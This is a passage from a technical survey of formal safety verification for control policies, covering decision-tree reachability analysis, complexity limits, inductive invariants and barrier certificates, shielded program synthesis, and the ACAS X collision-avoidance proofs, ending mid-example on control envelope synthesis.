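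A more drastic measure is merging, in which the verifier replaces several pieces with one set that encloses them all. This limits the number of pieces but adds states that no run reaches. In the small system the added states are harmless, because the pieces always fit in the interval from −0.3 to 0.3. In the lamp-post example, merging the two groups of positions brings back the false alarm.

A verifier can also cut the start set into many small parts before the analysis. A small part is more likely to fall entirely on one side of each test, and its enclosure tends to grow less. König and colleagues divide the start positions in their Mountain Car task into 16,384 strips and check each strip separately. The number of parts needed grows quickly with the state dimension. For example, cutting each of six variables into ten intervals gives a million parts.

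### Decision trees in continuous time

The small system moves in whole steps, but a physical machine keeps moving between decisions. Suppose a vehicle must stay below position 1, and its position t seconds after a decision is 0.9 + t − t². If the controller reads the sensors once a second, the position is 0.9 at both readings. Halfway between them it is 1.15, so a check of the readings alone misses the violation.

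Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, presented what they describe as the first algorithm to close this gap for decision trees. Their environment is a system of differential equations, ẋ = f(x, u), where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. Every τ seconds the tree reads the state and picks an action, which then stays constant until the next reading. The algorithm alternates between two procedures:

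- The tree procedure sends a set of states down the tree. At each test it compares the set's range in the tested variable with the threshold. If the whole range is on one side, the set follows that branch uncut. Otherwise the procedure cuts it in two.
- The environment procedure follows the differential equations for one control period, using Taylor models. It returns one set that encloses every state during the period, for comparison with the bad states, and another that encloses the states at the end of the period, which goes back to the tree.

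The split into two procedures makes the correctness argument short. If both procedures return enclosures, the analysis is sound. If both are exact, the computed set is exactly the reachable set. In the implementation, neither is exact. Because cutting a Taylor model is hard, the tree procedure first replaces the model with its bounding box, and this step introduces most of the approximation error. The error accumulates if the policy changes its action often. When all the leaves that a set reaches prescribe the same action, the procedure skips the cut and avoids this error.

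The algorithm can also extend a proof to unlimited time by checking for a fixpoint, as in the small system. It compares the sets at the start of each control period with those at the start of earlier periods, and the analysis is complete when the new sets add no states on any branch. Containment is hard to check for Taylor models but easy for boxes, so the implementation runs the check only after a cut. The earlier sets are enclosures, so they include some states that no run reaches. The argument still holds because the analysis always propagates the whole enclosure, including those extra states.

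Schilling and colleagues tested the method on four systems, using a laptop. For most of them, the run time in the paper's table differs from the one in its text, and the paper does not explain why.

| System | State dimension | Tree nodes | Time span covered | Run time (table; text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 6 | 177 | 30 control periods | 84 s; 6.5 min |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 5 | 25 control periods, extended to unlimited time | 15 s; 40 s |
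| Acrobot, first tree | 4 | 7 | up to 500 control periods | 101 s; 100 s |
| Acrobot, second tree | 4 | 9 | up to 500 control periods | 113 s; 112 s |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 9 | up to 132 steps | 7 s; 16 s |

The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has to follow a path of straight segments without leaving a corridor around the path. Its tree imitates a neural network from 500 recorded decisions and chooses among eight combinations of pitch, roll and thrust. In the starting states, two of the position variables vary by 0.05 in either direction and the other four variables are exactly zero. The proof covers all these states at once, while an earlier proof for the network had to divide them into 16 parts.

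The cart-pole policy is short enough to print in full:

```
if angle <= -0.014
    then push left
    else if spin <= -0.201
        then push left
        else push right
```

Unlike the ten-step proof by Bastani and colleagues, this proof uses the full nonlinear equations and covers the motion between decisions. It shows that the angle stays below 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees, over 25 control periods of 0.02 seconds. (The paper gives the unit as degrees, but its equations use radians.) The fixpoint check extends this bound to unlimited time, so Schilling and colleagues conclude that the policy can balance the pole forever.

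That conclusion applies only to the pole. The fixpoint exists only for the angle and the spin, which is enough for the pole because neither the tree's tests nor the pole's equations involve the cart's position or speed. But the proof doesn't limit how far the cart travels, and the version of the task that König and colleagues use also counts leaving the track as a failure.

The acrobot is two rods joined end to end, which must swing up until the free end reaches a certain height. Its equations are the most complicated of the four, and the proof covers only a single starting point and a region 0.001 radians wide in each angle. Mountain Car moves in discrete steps, and all its runs reach the top within 132 of the 200 steps allowed. König and colleagues point out that earlier proofs for this task, including this one, cover only 15 to 30 per cent of the start positions in the standard environment.

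All the trees except the quadrotor's are very small, but Schilling and colleagues argue that the number of nodes is a poor measure of difficulty, since some leaves are never used and others share an action. In their experience, difficulty depends most on how often the reachable set straddles a boundary. They also tried a version of cart-pole in which the pole starts hanging down and the policy must first swing it up, but they could not verify it.

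They also encoded the same policies for JuliaReach, a general reachability analysis library for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with abrupt switches. It stalled as soon as it had to cut a set. On cart-pole, it completed four control periods in 22 seconds and then got stuck in the fifth. A general tool has to consider every possible switch from one action to another, whereas the specialised algorithm follows only the branches of the tree that the set can take. The tree structure therefore helped verification here, but only with an algorithm written to exploit it.

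### Limits that no algorithm can remove

To separate the difficulty caused by the policy from that caused by the environment, Schilling and colleagues also studied the simplest possible environment, where the next state is the current state plus the action. Even there, the reach-avoid problem is undecidable for unlimited time, so no algorithm can finish with the correct answer for every such tree.

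The proof turns a decision tree into a computer. A two-counter machine is a very simple model of a computer that can nevertheless carry out any computation. It has two whole-number counters and a numbered list of instructions, each of which adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. Here is a made-up program:

```
line 1: add 1 to a
line 2: if a is zero, go to line 1
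line 3: stop
```

The same program can be written as a policy. The state consists of the counters a and b and the current line, and each action lists the changes to these three numbers:

```
if line <= 1
    then (+1, 0, +1)
    else if line <= 2
        then if a <= 0
            then (0, 0, -1)
            else (0, 0, +1)
        else (0, 0, -3)
```

From the start (a, b, line) = (0, 0, 1), the closed loop moves to (1, 0, 2), (1, 0, 3), and then (1, 0, 0). Line 0 is the goal, and the loop reaches it exactly when the program stops. Any program for the machine translates into a tree in this way, so an algorithm that solved the reach-avoid problem for all trees could decide whether any program stops. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

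The construction rules out only a verifier that is sound, complete and certain to finish on every tree. Particular policies can still be proved safe, as the cart-pole result shows. The construction also depends on counters that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to a machine whose variables stay within fixed ranges.

With a fixed horizon, the problem becomes decidable, but Schilling and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the calculation takes.

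A procedure that guesses an unsafe starting state and follows its run needs little memory, because it stores only the current state and the number of steps taken. A counter that goes up to a trillion takes just 40 bits. A classical theorem shows that a systematic search can replace the guessing with only moderately more memory.

The hardness proof again builds a computer, this time with a fixed amount of memory. Each memory cell has its own state variable, and two more variables hold the position of the reading head and the machine's internal state. The tree looks up the internal state, the position and the symbol at that position, and the leaf makes the corresponding change. For a machine with three internal states, three positions and four symbols, the tree has 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 leaves. A fast verifier for all decision trees would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, which most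 computer scientists think is impossible.

These results show that expressing a policy as a program does not guarantee that it is easy to verify. The environment in both proofs only performs addition, so all the difficulty comes from the policy, which is made of simple threshold tests. Small trees can still be easy to verify in practice.

### Decision logic for several agents

The trees so far choose a force or a thrust at every reading. Programs in vehicles often work at a higher level, choosing a manoeuvre such as a lane change and leaving the steering to another controller. Li, Braught and colleagues (2026), in *Verse*, present a library that verifies such programs for several interacting agents. The user writes each agent's decision logic as an ordinary Python function. In simplified notation, their highway example reads:

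```
if mode is Cruise and the other car is in the same lane
   and it is 6 to 8 metres ahead and a left lane exists
    then mode = SwitchLeft
if mode is SwitchLeft and y >= 2.5
    then mode = Cruise
```

Here y is the car's sideways position. A map defines the lanes and the permitted changes between them, and a sensor model defines what each agent can observe of the others. Li and colleagues prove that translating such a scenario into a standard hybrid system preserves its behaviour exactly, so a safety result for one also holds for the other.

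The verifier builds a tree in which each node contains one mode per agent and a set of continuous values such as positions and speeds. From each node, it moves the set forward by a short time, checks which if-conditions the set could satisfy, and adds a branch for each resulting change of mode. If the sensors have an error of up to half a metre, it widens the range of the other agents' positions by that amount before checking the conditions. At every node, it tests the safety requirements, for example that any two vehicles stay at least a metre apart.

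The largest scenario has seven cars on five parallel lanes, with four variables per car, for a state dimension of 28. The analysis explored 37 combinations of modes in 90 seconds on a laptop. Three cars on a road network imported from a standard map format took 41 seconds, and three drones in a pair of stacked corridors took 12 seconds. In another case, three cars passed the check on straight lanes, but the analysis reported a possible collision after the researchers changed the map to curved lanes. Because Verse works with enclosures, such a report can be a false alarm.

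The program under analysis is only part of the controller in these examples. A conventional steering algorithm drives the cars along their lanes, and a neural network flies the drones. Verse treats this lower level as a simulator it can run but not inspect. Its usual engine, DryVR, runs simulations and fits a bound on how quickly neighbouring runs can drift apart, so the proof is only as reliable as that bound.

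Li and colleagues tested how the method scales on a line of cars. The first car brakes, and each of the others brakes when a car ahead is within 18 metres. Each car can be cruising, braking or stopped, so four cars have 3⁴ = 81 combinations of modes. They compared Verse with JuliaReach. The true smallest gap between two cars is between 11.5 and 12.9 metres.

| Cars | Combinations visited by Verse | Verse, time | JuliaReach, time | Verse, proven gap | JuliaReach, proven gap |
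|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 1.8 s | 78 s | 11.1 m | 11.9 m |
| 3 | 7 of 27 | 6.2 s | 243 s | 7.7 m | 11.9 m |
| 4 | 11 of 81 | 21.5 s | 447 s | 4.3 m | 12.0 m |

Verse is much faster because it creates only the combinations that the cars can reach. In a lane-change scenario with two cars, it visited 5 combinations, while the model for JuliaReach needed 11,025.

Verse stores its sets as boxes, so it loses the connection between one car's position and the next car's, and all the uncertainty about each car carries over to the car behind it. As a result, the proven gap shrinks by about 3.4 metres with every additional car. If that continued, a fifth car would reduce it to about 0.8 metres. This scenario requires 1 metre, so the proof would fail even though the cars never come close to each other.

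The most extreme case was a gearbox model whose parts collide frequently. Verse puts a new box around the set at each collision, and its final set was about 1,900 times as wide as the initial one, compared with 18 times for CORA, another reachability tool, and 2 times for JuliaReach.

Li and colleagues also tested a controller that reads its sensors 100 times a second, using a two-variable system that runs for one second. When they included the readings in the simulated motion, the final set was 1.2 times as wide as the initial one. When they modelled each reading as a separate event, with a new box each time, it was 105 times as wide and the analysis took 16 times as long. With a controller whose output jumps between fixed levels, as a decision tree's does, the factors rose to 3.5 and 128. For a policy with many jumps and frequent readings, how the user sets up the model can therefore determine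 whether a proof succeeds.

### Hundreds of dimensions without a policy

The closed loops with a decision tree described above have at most six state variables, and Verse's largest scenario has 28. Reachability analysis can handle many more when the dynamics are linear and no set of states has to be cut. Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026) verified seven such systems, with between 8 and 578 variables, in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*. The systems include models of a building and a space station, and none has a policy that reacts to the state. Each evolves according to ẋ = Ax + u, where A is a fixed matrix and u is a disturbance that can vary freely within given limits.

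Part of the speed comes from never computing the full set. If the requirement is that the first variable stay below 0.5, only the largest value of that variable matters. For a zonotope, the largest value in a direction ℓ is

> ℓ·c + |ℓ·g₁| + … + |ℓ·g_p|.

After a linear step with matrix M, the new set's largest value in direction ℓ equals the old set's largest value in direction Mᵀℓ, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. The verifier can therefore propagate a single direction backwards in time instead of a 578-dimensional set forwards.

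The rest comes from choosing the time steps according to the requirement. Earlier fixed-step methods use the same step throughout, so it has to be small enough for the moment when the system comes closest to the bad states. The new algorithm starts with a large step. If the enclosure touches the bad states, the algorithm halves the step and tries again, and after several successes it doubles the step. For a model of heat flow with 200 variables, it needed 28 steps where a fixed-step method took 20,000. For the system with 578 variables, over a time span of 20 units, it took 2.6 seconds, compared with 123 and 688 seconds for two earlier algorithms.

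High dimension alone is therefore a weaker obstacle than the figures for decision trees suggest. The difficulty comes from combining many dimensions with nonlinear motion or cuts. Bjørn and colleagues leave systems with switches to future work. They expect the method to detect when a set meets a switching condition, but each switch requires new preparatory calculations and adds approximation error. A decision tree can force a switch at every reading.

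## Proofs that hold for unlimited time

A proof for ten steps leaves the eleventh open, and a machine may run for years. An inductive invariant covers all future steps by examining just one. It is a set I of states that meets three conditions:

```
start:   every allowed start lies in I
safety:  no bad state lies in I
step:    if s lies in I, so does the next state f(s, π(s))
```

Every run begins in I, and the step condition ensures that every state in I is followed by another state in I. By induction, the whole run stays in I. Since I contains no bad state, the run never reaches one.

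The safe set itself, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, is too large a candidate for the small system because it contains states from which the policy can't recover. It fails the step condition, since a deviation of 1 moves to 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. This failure doesn't make the system unsafe, because no run from the allowed starts comes near 1.

A smaller interval from −c to c may work. Its largest deviation, c, moves to 1.5c − 0.3, which is no more than c as long as c is at most 0.6. A deviation of 0 moves to 0.3, so c must be at least 0.3. The negative side gives the same limits. Every c from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore gives an inductive invariant that proves the policy safe forever. The fixpoint test found the smallest of these intervals by propagating sets. The largest is more useful because it covers every starting deviation between −0.6 and 0.6.

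Checking a candidate takes comparatively little computation. The step condition contains one copy of the policy however long the machine runs, and for a decision tree it splits into one check per leaf. The toy Pong tree has 16 leaves, so it would need 16 checks for each situation the ball can be in, whereas the 40-step formula allowed up to 16⁴⁰ sequences of leaves. Finding a candidate that passes is harder than checking one.

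### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

A convenient way to describe a candidate set is by the sign of a function. A barrier certificate is a function E with these properties, where s′ is the state after s:

```
E(s) > 0             for every bad state s
E(s) <= 0            for every start s
E(s') - E(s) <= 0    for every state s
```

The states with E(s) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant. The converse doesn't hold, because a function can define an invariant this way without having all the required properties. For example, x² − 0.36 is zero or negative exactly on the interval from −0.6 to 0.6, which is an invariant of the small system. But when the deviation x moves from 0 to 0.3, the function rises from −0.36 to −0.27. This violates the last property, which rules out any rise, even deep inside the set.

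*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) uses the conditions in this strict form because the functions that satisfy them then form a convex set, which efficient solvers can search. The set is convex because any weighted average of two functions that satisfy the conditions also satisfies them.

In continuous time, it is enough to look at the boundary of the set, because a continuous motion cannot leave without crossing it. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, derive the test from a theorem by the mathematician Mitio Nagumo. They describe the set by h(s) ≥ 0, so the sign is the other way round. For a smooth h whose gradient ∇h is nonzero on the boundary, a policy keeps the state inside if

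> ∇h(s) · f(s, π(s)) ≥ 0 wherever h(s) = 0,

where f now gives the rate at which the state changes. At every boundary point, the motion has to point inwards or along the edge. A system that moves in whole steps can jump over the boundary, so there the verifier must check the interior too.

Stability needs a different function. A Lyapunov function V for a region U around the target state 0 satisfies:

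```
V(0) = 0
V(s) > 0                       for every other s in U
dV/dt = ∇V(s)·f(s, π(s)) < 0   for every other s in U
```

V behaves like the height of a ball in a bowl. If U consists of all states up to a certain height, a run that starts in U only goes downhill and ends at the bottom. Such a U is an invariant, so it also proves safety if it contains every starting state and no bad state.

### Sum-of-squares optimisation

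To find E or V automatically, the user usually fixes its form as a polynomial and leaves the coefficients open. Each condition then requires some polynomial to be non-negative, either everywhere or in a given region. Deciding this is hard in general, so the solver settles for a stricter property that is easier to check. A sum of squares can never be negative, as in this example:

> 2x² + 2xy + y² = x² + (x + y)².

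To show that a polynomial p is a sum of squares, the solver looks for a symmetric matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues such that p(s) = m(s)ᵀ Q m(s), where m(s) lists all products of the variables of degree up to half that of p. Such a Q exists exactly when p is a sum of squares. This is a convex problem, and the unknown coefficients of E enter it linearly, so the solver can find the certificate and its proof in a single search.

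If p has to be non-negative only where another polynomial g is non-negative, the solver also looks for a multiplier λ such that both λ and p − λg are sums of squares. Wherever g is non-negative, λg is too, and p is at least λg, so p cannot be negative there.

The method is sound but incomplete. Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, and a suitable certificate may need a higher degree than the user allowed.

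A polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n+d)!/(n!·d!) coefficients, and this number explains most of the cost:

| Variables | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | 15 | 70 | 495 |
| 16 | 153 | 4,845 | 735,471 |

Nonlinear dynamics also raise the degree of the polynomial in the step condition. The condition contains E(s′), so if the environment cubes a variable, a certificate of degree 4 leads to a polynomial of degree 12.

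Zhu and colleagues measured how the degree of the invariant affects verification time. For a line of eight cars with 16 variables, verification took 173 seconds at degree 2 and 540 seconds at degree 4, and at degree 8 they had found no adequate invariant after two hours. For a pendulum with two variables, two hours were not enough at degree 2, but going from degree 4 to degree 8 added only one second. A low degree may be too simple to express any invariant, and a high degree takes too long to compute when there are many variables.

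Wang and colleagues recommend classical constructions when the equations are known and the state has few variables. When it has many, they prefer learned functions, often neural networks, which need less manual tuning. A learned function proves nothing until someone checks that it meets the conditions, and they note that calling a function a "certificate" does not mean this check is efficient.

### A stable tree for cart-pole

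Bastani and colleagues used sum-of-squares optimisation to prove that a cart-pole tree was stable. Their earlier tree and the network it came from were not stable, so they replaced the network as teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that computes a controller from the equations of motion by repeatedly approximating them with linear ones. VIPER extracted a 3-node tree from the new teacher. Each of the tree's two leaves has a linear formula for the force.

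Near the upright position only one leaf is active, so the policy there is a single linear formula. The proof has three stages:

1. Replace the cart-pole equations with a Taylor polynomial of degree 5.
2. Take V(s) = sᵀPs, a bowl with elliptical cross-sections, and choose the numbers in P so that V is a Lyapunov function for the linear approximation of the closed loop.
3. Find the largest height ρ up to which V also works for the degree-5 equations.

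The last stage solves this problem:

> maximise ρ such that, for all s,
> (sᵀΛs)(sᵀP f(s)) + (ρ − sᵀPs)·|s|² ≤ 0 and sᵀΛs ≥ 0.

Here f(s) is the rate at which the closed loop's state s changes, Λ is a second table of numbers that the solver chooses, and sᵀP f(s) is half the rate at which V changes. Wherever V is below ρ and s is not 0, the second term is positive, so the inequality can hold only if V is falling.

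The solver took 3.9 seconds and returned ρ = 3.75. The resulting region contains every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero. For the angle, 0.03 radians is about 1.7 degrees. The researchers also ran a method that checks the state space piece by piece. After more than ten minutes, it had verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume, which makes it about 5,600 times narrower in each of the four dimensions.

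The researchers acknowledge that the proof treats the Taylor polynomial as the true motion and covers only the neighbourhood of one leaf. Their extension of the result from the leaf to the tree also has a gap. They take the part of the bowl on the active leaf's side of the threshold, but a run can start there, cross the threshold on its way down and come under the other leaf's formula. The argument is complete only if the whole bowl lies on one side, and the paper doesn't give the threshold needed to check this.

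The computation needed no human guidance, but the researchers had to notice that the original policies were unstable, find a better teacher and choose the form of V.

### Finding a program and its invariant together

A stable controller isn't necessarily a safe one. Zhu and colleagues found that linear quadratic regulators could regularly violate their safety constraints, because the method takes no account of which states are unsafe. They made safety part of the search instead. Their algorithm starts from a trained neural network and looks for a program that resembles it, together with an invariant that proves the program safe:

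1. Pick a start state that no invariant covers yet and draw a region around it, at first as wide as the whole start set.
2. Run candidate programs from that region and adjust their coefficients at random, keeping changes that bring the outputs closer to the network's. Unsafe states carry a large penalty.
3. Ask a sum-of-squares solver for an invariant that contains the region's start states.
4. If the solver finds none, halve the width of the region and return to stage 2. Otherwise, store the program with its invariant.
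5. Ask Z3 whether any start state lies outside all the stored invariants. If so, begin again from that state.

In this loop, a counterexample is an initial state that no proof covers yet. The system may still be safe from that state, because the solver may have failed to find an invariant that exists. The loop could in principle run forever on ever smaller regions, but it finished on every system tested.

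They illustrate it with the Duffing oscillator, a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

```
rate of change of x = y
rate of change of y = -0.6*y - x - x^3 + a
```

The starts have x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and both variables must stay between −5 and 5. The first round produced the policy a = 0.39x − 1.41y and an invariant of degree 4. This invariant misses a corner of the start set, and Z3 returned the uncovered state x = 2.249, y = 2. A second round, started from there, produced another linear policy whose invariant covers the rest. The finished program is:

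```
if E1(x, y) <= 0
    then a = 0.39*x - 1.41*y
    else if E2(x, y) <= 0
        then a = 0.88*x - 2.34*y
        else abort
```

E1 and E2 are the polynomials of the two invariants, so the program selects each policy by testing the invariant proved for it. When E1 ≤ 0, the program runs the upper policy, which keeps E1 ≤ 0. When only E2 ≤ 0 holds, it runs the lower policy, which keeps E2 ≤ 0, and it switches to the upper policy if the run enters the region where E1 ≤ 0. The run therefore stays in the union of the two regions, which contains every initial state and no unsafe state, so the program never reaches "abort".

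Proving safety for unlimited time makes the program harder to read. When Zhu and colleagues required a pendulum to stay within 23 degrees of upright, the program needed three branches. Each branch tests a polynomial of degree 4 with 13 terms, and the largest coefficient is 115,496. A person can read the linear policies but will learn little from the tests.

The researchers use the program mainly as a shield. Before each action, the shield predicts the next state under the network's choice. If that state lies in the invariant, the network acts, and otherwise the program does. The run stays inside the invariant in both cases, so the combination is safe in the model even though the network is unverified. They tested 15 systems with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. "Failures" in the table are violations by the network alone, and "interventions" are the decisions the shield overrode.

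| System | State dimension | Branches | Synthesis time | Run-time overhead | Failures | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven simpler systems | 2–4 | 1 | 41–168 s | 2.0–8.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 67 s | 6.4% | 182 | 185 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 1,107 s | 9.7% | 60 | 65 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 998 s | 5.6% | 47 | 1,799 |
| Self-driving | 4 | 1 | 185 s | 4.7% | 61 | 236 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 1 | 183 s | 8.7% | 36 | 64 |
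| Four-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 609 s | 3.2% | 8 | 8 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 1,217 s | 6.1% | 40 | 1,080 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 618 s | 21.3% | 371 | 93,703 |

The shield prevented all the failures. The number of variables only weakly predicts the synthesis time, since the two-variable pendulum, with its strict limit and three branches, took almost as long as the eight-car platoon. The largest system is also somewhat less difficult than its 18 variables suggest, because 16 of them belong to a filter that smooths the signal of a two-variable oscillator.

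On that system the shield overrode nearly 2% of the network's decisions, and about a quarter of the interventions were unnecessary. The eight-car platoon also had many more interventions than failures, but there the network often proposed another unsafe action at the step after a correction, so one dangerous episode needed several corrections.

A user could also run the verified program without the network. The program alone took more steps to settle than the shielded network in every benchmark, including 1,913 versus 681 on cart-pole and 514 versus 146 on self-driving.

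The network was still useful for finding the program. For a pendulum with a tight limit on the force, Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear policy directly and failed despite much tuning. They quickly found one that worked when they used a network as the teacher.

They also changed the environment after training and kept the old network. Building a new shield took 239 seconds for a cart-pole with a longer pole and 581 seconds for a heavier pendulum, whereas training each of these larger networks had taken at least 1,500 seconds. When they added an obstacle to the self-driving task, the new shield took 392 seconds to build but intervened 108,320 times, so fewer of the old network's actions were used.

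The cart-pole proof covers more than the unlimited-time proof by Schilling and colleagues, which limits only the pole's motion. Here the cart must also stay within 0.3 metres of its starting point. On the other hand, Schilling and colleagues follow the differential equations with guaranteed error bounds, while Zhu and colleagues use a simpler model of each 0.01-second step:

> next state = state + 0.01 × (rate of change at the start of the step).

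This is Euler's method, which the researchers acknowledge can be inaccurate for strongly nonlinear equations. They also replace sines and similar terms with Taylor polynomials. Their model allows for disturbances within fixed limits, but they propose to estimate those limits by fitting normal distributions to observations. A normal distribution is unbounded, so limits chosen this way hold only with a certain probability.

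The user only has to specify the equations, the initial states and the unsafe states, and choose the form of the program and a maximum degree for the invariant. In all 15 benchmarks, the program was linear and the maximum degree was 4, and the search took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes.

### Proving a set of actions safe instead of one policy

Each of these invariants applies to one policy, so a new policy needs a new proof. This can be avoided with a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are acceptable in each state, usually several. Once every run that respects the envelope has been proved safe, each concrete policy only has to stay inside it.

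Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for such proofs. Its central formula, p → [α]q, means that every run of program α from a state where p holds ends in a state where q holds. The programs can mix computer instructions with physical motion:

```
x := e           set x to the value of e
x := *           set x to any value at all
?Q               continue only if Q holds
a ∪ b            do either a or b
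{x' = f & Q}     follow the differential equation while Q holds
a*               repeat a any number of times
```

In the small system, suppose that the machine can apply any correction between −0.3 and 0.3. An envelope and its safety claim then look like this:

```
-0.1 <= x <= 0.2  ->
  [ ( u := *;
      ?(-0.3 <= u <= 0.3  and  -0.6 <= 1.5*x + u <= 0.6);
      x := 1.5*x + u
    )* ]  (-1 <= x <= 1)
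```

The program picks any correction, discards it unless it passes the test, and moves to the next state. In this logic, proving a claim about a loop requires an invariant that meets the start, safety and step conditions. The interval from −0.6 to 0.6 meets all three, and the step condition follows directly from the test.

The proof must also show that the test accepts at least one action in every state. Otherwise, the program could have no way to continue, and the claim would hold only because there were no further runs to consider. Here the correction u = −0.5x always passes because it leaves the deviation unchanged.

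The same proof now works for any number of policies. The tree from the running example applies +0.3 or −0.3, which keeps any state between −0.6 and 0.6 in that range at the next step, so the tree lies inside the envelope. The policy u = −0.5x does too. A policy that always applies −0.3 does not, because it would move a deviation of −0.4 to −0.9. These checks contain no loop or differential equation, so they are about as easy as the single-decision checks that need no environment.

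KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic. A person typically supplies the invariants and guides the proof where the automatic search gets stuck, and the software checks that each step follows from the logic's rules.

### Collision avoidance for airliners

The best-known application of this approach concerns ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent mid-air collisions. It advises the pilot to change or keep the aircraft's vertical speed, for example to climb at at least 1,500 feet per minute. It aims to keep two aircraft from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

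The policy is a table of scores that engineers computed in advance by optimising the expected outcome in a probabilistic model of encounters. In flight, the system interpolates between entries and chooses the advisory with the best score. The table is not readable, but like a decision tree it divides the state space into regions, each with a simple formula. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, count 29,212,664 such regions in five dimensions and judge it intractable to verify the table directly as a hybrid system. They therefore worked out, without using the table, the conditions under which each advisory is safe, and then compared the table with those conditions.

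The safe region of an advisory depends on the slowest climb that a pilot who obeys it could fly. If the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that speed, then keeps climbing at least that fast. The slowest climb is therefore a parabola followed by a straight line. Every other path that obeys the advisory lies above it, so the advisory is safe if the intruder stays at least 100 feet below this path whenever the two aircraft are horizontally close.

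For example, suppose an aircraft is in level flight and an intruder approaches at the same altitude. If the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft reaches a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) after about 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It has climbed 100 feet after 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder needs more than 5.6 seconds to come within 500 feet horizontally. At a closing speed of 600 knots, this requires an initial distance of slightly more than one nautical mile.

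The more realistic model in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) allows the pilot up to five seconds to react, during which the aircraft may accelerate in the wrong direction at a third of gravitational acceleration. In the same example, the aircraft could first drop by more than 270 feet, and the warning time needed rises to about 30 seconds, which corresponds to a distance of five nautical miles.

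In the notation of *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), slightly simplified, the safety theorem reads:

```
(init and L)  ->
  [ ( (advisory; ?L  ∪  skip);  acc;  motion )* ]  nocol
```

L means that the intruder is in the current advisory's safe region. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that satisfies L or keeps the old one ("skip"). The pilot then chooses an acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move. The theorem is that no collision occurs ("nocol"), however many rounds follow. The model is a control envelope in the sense above because it permits every advisory that satisfies L and does not refer to the table.

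Jeannin and colleagues needed two versions of L, which they proved equivalent. One quantifies over all future times, which made the proof in KeYmaera X easier. The other consists of explicit inequalities that a computer can evaluate quickly for millions of states.

Jeannin and colleagues examined run 13, then the most recent version of ACAS X for normal operations. Its score table combines two sub-tables, of 698,819 and 38,053,125 points. They compared the table's advisories at the grid points with those the theorem allows. They found that parts of the table are provably safe. In other parts they found counterexamples in which following the table could lead to a collision, and they reported these to the development team.

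A counterexample of this kind shows a possible problem that needs a closer look, because the safe regions require an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. The 2016 version therefore adds regions for advisories that are acceptable as long as a suitable correction can still follow. The researchers found these regions especially helpful for preventive advice such as "do not climb", and used them to find more unexpected behaviour.

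The theorem also relies on the strong assumptions that neither aircraft turns, the intruder keeps a constant velocity, and the sensors are perfect. The comparison leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for instance near the ground.

Later work relaxed some of these restrictions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game between the aircraft. In *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues developed a verified test for whole sequences of vertical manoeuvres and used it in an independent evaluation of run 15, the final version.

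The ACAS X proof took far more human work than the proofs for cart-pole and the other benchmarks. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the interaction with KeYmaera X alone took on the order of hundreds of hours. That paper's method derives the explicit inequalities from the aircraft's path automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* reduces another part of the work by transferring the finished proof from the quantified version of L to the explicit one. The original safe regions contain symbols instead of fixed numbers for quantities such as the pilot's acceleration, so the team could reuse them as the system changed.

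### Computing the envelope automatically

In the ACAS X work, people had to invent the safe regions before they could prove anything about them. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) computes the envelope from a description of the problem, written as a game between two players. Angel makes the controller's decisions and Demon makes the environment's, such as how long a motion lasts or how hard another car brakes. Angel wins if the requirement holds whatever Demon does.

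The algorithm attaches a formula to each point in the game, describing states from which Angel can still win. Together the formulas form a subvalue map. The envelope they define lets Angel take, at each decision, any action that leads to a state satisfying the next formula.

The paper's introductory example has a position x, a speed v and a number a. Angel has to keep x above 0. In each round, she chooses between two moves:

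- add a to v as many times as she likes
- subtract 1 from v and set a to any value

Then x changes at speed v for as long as Demon wants. If v is negative at that point, Demon can wait until x falls below 0, so Angel must make sure that x > 0 and v ≥ 0 before the motion starts. Working backwards from there gives a condition for each move:

```
adding is allowed if       x > 0 and (v >= 0 or a > 0)
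subtracting is allowed if  x > 0 and v >= 1
```

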